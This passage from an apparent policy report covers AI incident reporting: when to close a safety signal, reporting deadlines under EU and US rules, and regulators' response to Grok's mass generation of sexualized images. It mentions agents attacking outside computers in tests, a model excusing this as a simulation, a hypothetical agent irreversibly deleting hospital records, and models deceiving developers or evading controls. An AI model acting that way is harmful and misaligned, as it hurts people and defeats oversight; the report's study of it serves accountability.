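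METR (2026) worded a similar statement well when it checked whether AI agents had attacked anyone during its own tests. It wrote that it had done an "initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence of such attacks. Readers could have judged the result better if METR had also said how many tests it scanned and how. It promised more detail "soon", but a date would have been better.

When a statement turns out to be wrong, the company should add a dated note that gives both the old and new versions, as Anthropic did on September 10. The note belongs on the original page as well as in any later report, since people will keep linking to the original.

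### When to close a signal

The European drug regulators' test for a refuted signal, that investigators could not establish a causal link, is too weak for AI, because a poor investigation will also fail to establish one. If nobody has looked properly, the honest label is "unconfirmed". Staff can reasonably close a signal as refuted when:

- they have written down what it claims, including the model version, the product and the dates;
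- they have run a check that would probably have found the problem, and have tried that check on known cases;
- the check covered the records in question, which Anthropic's July search did not;
- they have tested any innocent explanation, using evidence other than the model's own account.

Suppose an alert reports that a model has attacked an outside computer, but the model wrote in its reasoning that the computer was part of a simulation. The reviewer should look up who owns the computer's address before deciding whether to close the alert. The lookup takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anything the model wrote.

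The amount of checking should also depend on the possible harm. In the earlier rollback example, a signal had a 14% chance of being real, and a check that found nothing reduced this to 3.5%. A second, independent check of the same quality that also found nothing would reduce it to 0.8%. If the fault does 5 units of harm a day and would otherwise go unnoticed for a month, it does 150 units of harm. The second check catches 80% of real faults, so it prevents about 4 units of harm on average, while a third would prevent about 1. If each check takes staff time worth 1 unit of harm, the second is worthwhile and the third is not. For a fault that could do a hundred times as much harm, staff should go on checking.

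The person who closes a signal should record the date, the evidence and what would reopen it, such as a similar report from an unconnected user or a check that turns out to be faulty. For example, when Anthropic learned in August that its July search had missed a batch of transcripts, staff should have reopened any signal they had closed because of that search.

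## Reporting to authorities, and how regulators act on early signals

A company may have to report an incident to a public authority long before it knows the cause. Deadlines for a first report range from 24 hours to 15 days, while Anthropic needed about six weeks to correct its first explanation of the 2026 break-ins. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much a company must know before it reports, and regulators have to decide what to do with a report that may be wrong.

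### The deadlines

The table compares the main AI rules with older ones for medicines and computer security.

| Rule | Applies from | First report due | What starts the clock | Certainty required | Can a fuller report follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The company learns of the serious incident | A reasonably likely link to the AI system; for a death, a suspected one | Yes |
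| EU code of practice (the most powerful general-purpose models) | August 2025 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | A reasonably likely link | Yes, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | The event meets the law's definition | Yes, as an amended report |
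| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | A reasonable belief, in the bill that legislators passed in 2025 | The 2025 bill asked only for a short, plain statement |
| US rules for drugs on sale | Long in force | 15 days for a reaction that is serious and not on the label | The company first receives the information | None about the cause | Yes, within 15 days of new information |
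| EU NIS2 directive (hospitals, power companies and other essential services) | October 2024 | 24 hours | The organization learns of a significant incident | The event has caused severe disruption or could | Yes, at 72 hours and again about a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (makers of software and connected devices) | September 11, 2026 | 24 hours | The maker learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are using | Reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw | Yes, at 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix for a flaw or about a month later for an incident |

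Article 73 covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of amendments published in July, the rules for most of these systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. A system already on sale before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Many of the systems in use will therefore be outside Article 73 for several years.

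The code of practice fills part of the gap. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Following the code is one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that signatories must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, give users and outsiders a clear way to report it, and keep the records for at least five years.

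California's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would not have qualified as a critical safety incident.

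New York's shorter deadline applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who reads a developer's records could find incidents that the developer never reported.

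The event that starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. A drug company's 15 days begin when somebody tells it that an identifiable patient took the drug and fell ill, whether or not the company believes the drug was responsible. Under SB 53, a developer's 15 days begin when it discovers an incident that meets the law's definition, so it can spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies. For Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which were far too mild for any of these laws, a clock started by the first complaints would have begun in early August, about five weeks before one started by a confirmed cause.

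To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a company to tell the authorities before it makes any change to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

### Reporting in stages

The computer security rules split a report into stages because an organization learns different things at different times. Under NIS2, the organization has to include little more in the 24-hour early warning than whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notice gives a first assessment of how serious the incident is. The final report, due a month after that notice, covers the probable cause and what the organization did about it.

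Each stage supports a different decision. An authority can use an early warning to alert other hospitals without knowing the cause. The 72-hour notice helps it decide whether to send people or keep watching. Regulators need the final report mainly to prevent a repeat.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that short deadlines cause problems when companies are expected to have already found the root cause or measured the full impact. Companies then either file unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. This is a good objection to requiring a single complete report after three days, but a much weaker one to requiring a staged report, since the first part doesn't have to include the cause.

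Reporting in stages takes time from the people trying to stop the harm, and a company can make its early warning too vague to act on. A short, fixed form mostly solves both problems. Someone can answer five factual questions in ten minutes, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any of them.

To see how the rules interact, suppose that in March 2027 a Belgian hospital uses an agent built on an American company's model. The hospital is subject to NIS2, while the developer has signed the EU code and is subject to SB 53. In the table, a day means 24 hours.

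| Hour | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 8 a.m.) | Staff find that the agent has permanently deleted medication records and their backups. The hospital's NIS2 clock starts. |
| 6 | A nurse who cannot see the earlier dose gives a patient a second one, and the patient becomes seriously ill. |
| 10 | The hospital sends the developer a complete log. The developer sees that its model was involved, and its clock under the code starts. So does its SB 53 clock, if it accepts that this was a loss of control. |
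| 24 | The hospital's early warning is due. |
| 34 | An urgent notice under SB 53 is due if, on reading the log, the developer realized that the fault puts other patients in imminent danger. |
| 58 | The developer's first report under the code is due, because the agent has irreversibly disrupted a hospital. |
| 72 | The hospital's fuller notice is due. |
| 370 (day 16) | The ordinary SB 53 report is due. |
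| About 730 (day 31) | The developer's first update under the code is due. The hospital's final report follows a few days later. |

The developer's deadlines depend on when the hospital sends the log. If the hospital had waited a week, every report from the developer could have come a week later. The developer might not report to California at all, because it could conclude that the agent had followed a badly worded instruction and that nobody had lost control of it. The Belgian authority gets the first warning but knows least about the model, so it should pass the warning on to the EU's AI Office the same day.

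### The Grok images

The clearest recent case of regulators acting on early evidence began without any formal report from the company, xAI. In late December 2025, users of X started asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, often to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the image-editing feature's launch to December 29. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

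Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Women who found altered pictures of themselves complained on X, including one who wrote "Immediately delete this" on January 5.

These complaints were much stronger evidence than most early signals because anyone could check them by looking at the pictures. When a user complains that a chatbot has become less intelligent, somebody has to run tests to find out whether it's true. It was still unclear how many such pictures there were and how many of the people in them had consented.

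#### How outsiders counted them

The first estimate came from AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 requests collected from December 25 to January 1, and was published on January 5. The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, published theirs on January 22.

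| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire | A sexualized image of a woman | A person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid |
| Share of images | 53% | 41% | 65% |
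| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The *Times* used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. CCDH took a random sample and scaled it up. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures: 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualized, and Grok had made about 4.6 million in total, so

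$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx3.0\text{ million}$$

With a sample that large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 either way. The definition affects the estimate far more. CCDH counted swimwear, men and children, while the *Times* counted only women and chose to be conservative, which probably explains most of the gap between CCDH's 3.0 million and the *Times*'s 1.8 million.

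CCDH's figure for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which scales up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Bouchaud's figure, that 2% of images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, is compatible with CCDH's 0.5% because AI Forensics counted everyone who looked that young, sexualized or not. AI Forensics also relied on Google's Gemini model to judge age, as its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains.

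None of the three estimates measured consent. CCDH warned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The best indirect evidence is in a policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that 95% of the requests were replies to other people's posts. Most users were evidently not editing pictures they had posted themselves.

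Such caveats are easily lost. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's number was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition included swimwear, so not every image that met it would be illegal.

#### What governments did

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, the day the first estimate came out, and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12.

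Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster and more forcefully, temporarily blocking Grok on January 10 and 11 respectively. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, India demanded that X remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back to the government. This order imposed the kind of reporting duty that other countries lacked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. On January 26, the EU opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, and said those risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

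Ofcom's first step was a letter with a four-day deadline. The letter would do almost no harm if the reports were exaggerated, so by the threshold rule it needed very little evidence. A national block needs more because it takes Grok away from everyone who uses it for something else. By January 10, though, the pictures were public and numbered in the millions, and both governments could lift their blocks at any time. The blocks also covered Grok's own app and website, where users could make sexual images in private. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that British law did not let the regulator investigate the creation of illegal images there. The law mainly covers what users share with one another and what search services show them.

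#### What changed on X

On January 8, X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

X introduced the first restriction before Indonesia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened its formal investigation, although AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) presents it as a response to the bans and investigations. Ofcom's letter, other governments' early statements and the public outcry are likelier causes. Any of the later steps could have contributed to the second restriction, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

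The second restriction, or something shortly before it, worked on X. AI Forensics' follow-up study, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. It found far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, on Grok's app and website. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Restricting new images also didn't remove existing ones. By CCDH's count, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children it had identified were still public on January 15.

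#### What the slower inquiries have found

Eleven months later, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has announced a decision. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within a week of opening its case. In February it announced that its own researchers would test X and Grok, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, describes one definite finding, that in certain circumstances accounts with no proof of age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this at once. The problem was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation.

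Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to children for now, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision.

Journalists and researchers have supplied most of the other evidence. *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

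On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions included the phrase "assume good intent", and that limiting the tool to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material has no place on X or in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. According to AsiaOne, both lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations, so courts will examine much of the same fast evidence that governments had in January.

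The slow inquiries have neither confirmed nor overturned the early estimates, because they were not meant to test them. Regulators have to show that a company broke a particular duty, and three million images do not prove that on their own. It was right to act before that proof was available, because the *Times* estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day.

At that rate, each day's delay did more harm than almost any mistaken letter could have. A company that took the full 72 hours allowed by a 72-hour deadline would have reported after 600,000 images. A 15-day deadline that began on December 31 would have expired on January 15, after X had made both of its changes. But SB 53 would not have required a report at all, because sexualized images are not among the four kinds of incident it covers.

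Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick, the ban also covers systems that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such material because the systems lack reasonable safeguards. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the existing one. Her complaint about enforcement is fair, but the new ban covers making an image as well as spreading it, and Ofcom's difficulty with the standalone app shows why that matters.

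### Too many reports or too few

Regulators could act early on Grok because it posted its pictures in public. If people had made them only in Grok's private app, outsiders could not have counted them, and governments would have depended on what xAI chose to disclose. Most AI incidents are hidden from outsiders in this way, which is the main argument for compulsory reporting.

A company also has reasons to play an incident down. During the worst days of the Grok episode, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 celebratory posts by Musk about Grok's users and features on January 7 and 8. The growth came partly from the abuse, so a manager who reported the abuse would have cast doubt on the growth. By June, SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing put the legal risks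 connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. A company facing such sums has a reason to fix its product, but its lawyers also have a reason to say as little as possible.

In a survey of company practices in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have had unpublished ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds and people on call. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it had run a full emergency drill and set up a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. Chinese rules already require developers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it. OpenAI and Z.ai were describing their own plans, and outsiders can't tell how well those plans work.

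A low reporting threshold, however, can bring in more reports than an agency can examine. Suppose a hypothetical agency has five analysts who each spend 30 hours a week on new reports, and each report takes three hours to read, check and answer. They can handle 50 reports a week. If 20 developers each send two a week, the analysts can keep up. If a broader definition leads each developer to send 20, the agency receives 400 and can properly examine only one in eight.

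The agency could use the two-stage screening described earlier. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 reports would take about 67 hours and leave time to examine 28 of them fully. This works only if ten minutes is enough to spot the serious ones, so a form for recording facts is more useful to the agency than a long narrative.

Early reports can also bring undeserved blame. A company that reports a suspicion and later finds nothing may already have received bad press that a competitor that never looked has avoided. Publicly ranking companies by number of reports would make this worse, because those with the best monitoring would look worst. Agencies could instead publish industry-wide totals and name a company only once they have confirmed an incident or when users need to protect themselves.

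These arguments mostly support different thresholds for different harms. A developer should report a death or serious injury on suspicion, as Article 73 requires, because such events are rare and a late report can mean another victim. A regulator would gain almost nothing from weekly reports of a suspected general decline in quality. The hardest cases are those like Grok's, where each act does limited damage but the system repeats it millions of times. A definition based on the worst single outcome will miss these cases, so the threshold should also depend on how many people the fault affects.

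### Near misses and protection for people who report early

No law in the table clearly requires an AI developer to report an ordinary near miss, because a near miss harms nobody. Reports of near misses can still be very useful to others. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any, so it is hard to judge how much the scheme achieves. xAI is not one of the six members the Forum lists, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other developers.

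The Forum wants voluntary sharing never to trigger a duty to report, since companies would otherwise share less. That is reasonable for true near misses but would be a bad rule for real incidents, because a developer could warn its competitors about a danger without telling the regulator.

NIS2 handles this better because an organization can voluntarily report a near miss without taking on new obligations by doing so. Authorities may also process mandatory reports first, so that a large number of voluntary ones doesn't delay urgent cases.

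Other rules also protect those who report. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not by itself increase an organization's liability. A drug company can send the FDA a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, and may still deny that it did. In American aviation, pilots and others report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The deadline gives people a reason to report before they know whether anyone else noticed.

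An AI scheme could offer the same terms. The law would protect early reports, but the agency could still investigate the facts behind them. A company that ignored its own alerts for months would gain nothing by eventually reporting.

Employees need protection too, since they may see evidence that their managers would prefer not to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, which suits early signals because they are often unconfirmed. But the protection covers only people whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who came across the same evidence by accident, might not be covered.

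### Whether agencies can sort what they receive

To act on a report, an agency needs people who can read a model's logs and argue with its developer. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is used to handling wildfires and earthquakes. The office can alert others quickly but will need technical help to judge whether a model has evaded its developer's controls.

Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office will receive the serious incident reports for AI systems built on the developer's own general-purpose model, and for those inside very large online platforms such as X. One specialized team should learn faster than 27 national ones, and it could notice when reports from different countries describe the same fault. But a backlog would build up if its staff did not grow with the number of reports. The amendments let the office recover its costs once it establishes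 that a company broke the rules, but it has to pay its analysts before then.

Ofcom is more experienced than most regulators. By January 2026 it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms in under a year and issued six fines. It called the X case a matter of the highest priority but still had to narrow the investigation in October to finish in reasonable time. An agency that receives AI incident reports every week could not investigate each one with the same priority.

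An agency could often do what Ofcom did in the first week: ask the company a specific question, set a deadline of a few days, and decide from the answer whether to go further. Someone at the agency has to be free to send the letter and read the reply. NIS2 requires authorities to respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and to give practical advice if the organization asks for it. For a hospital that has just lost its medication records, that response may be the most useful part of the reporting requirement.
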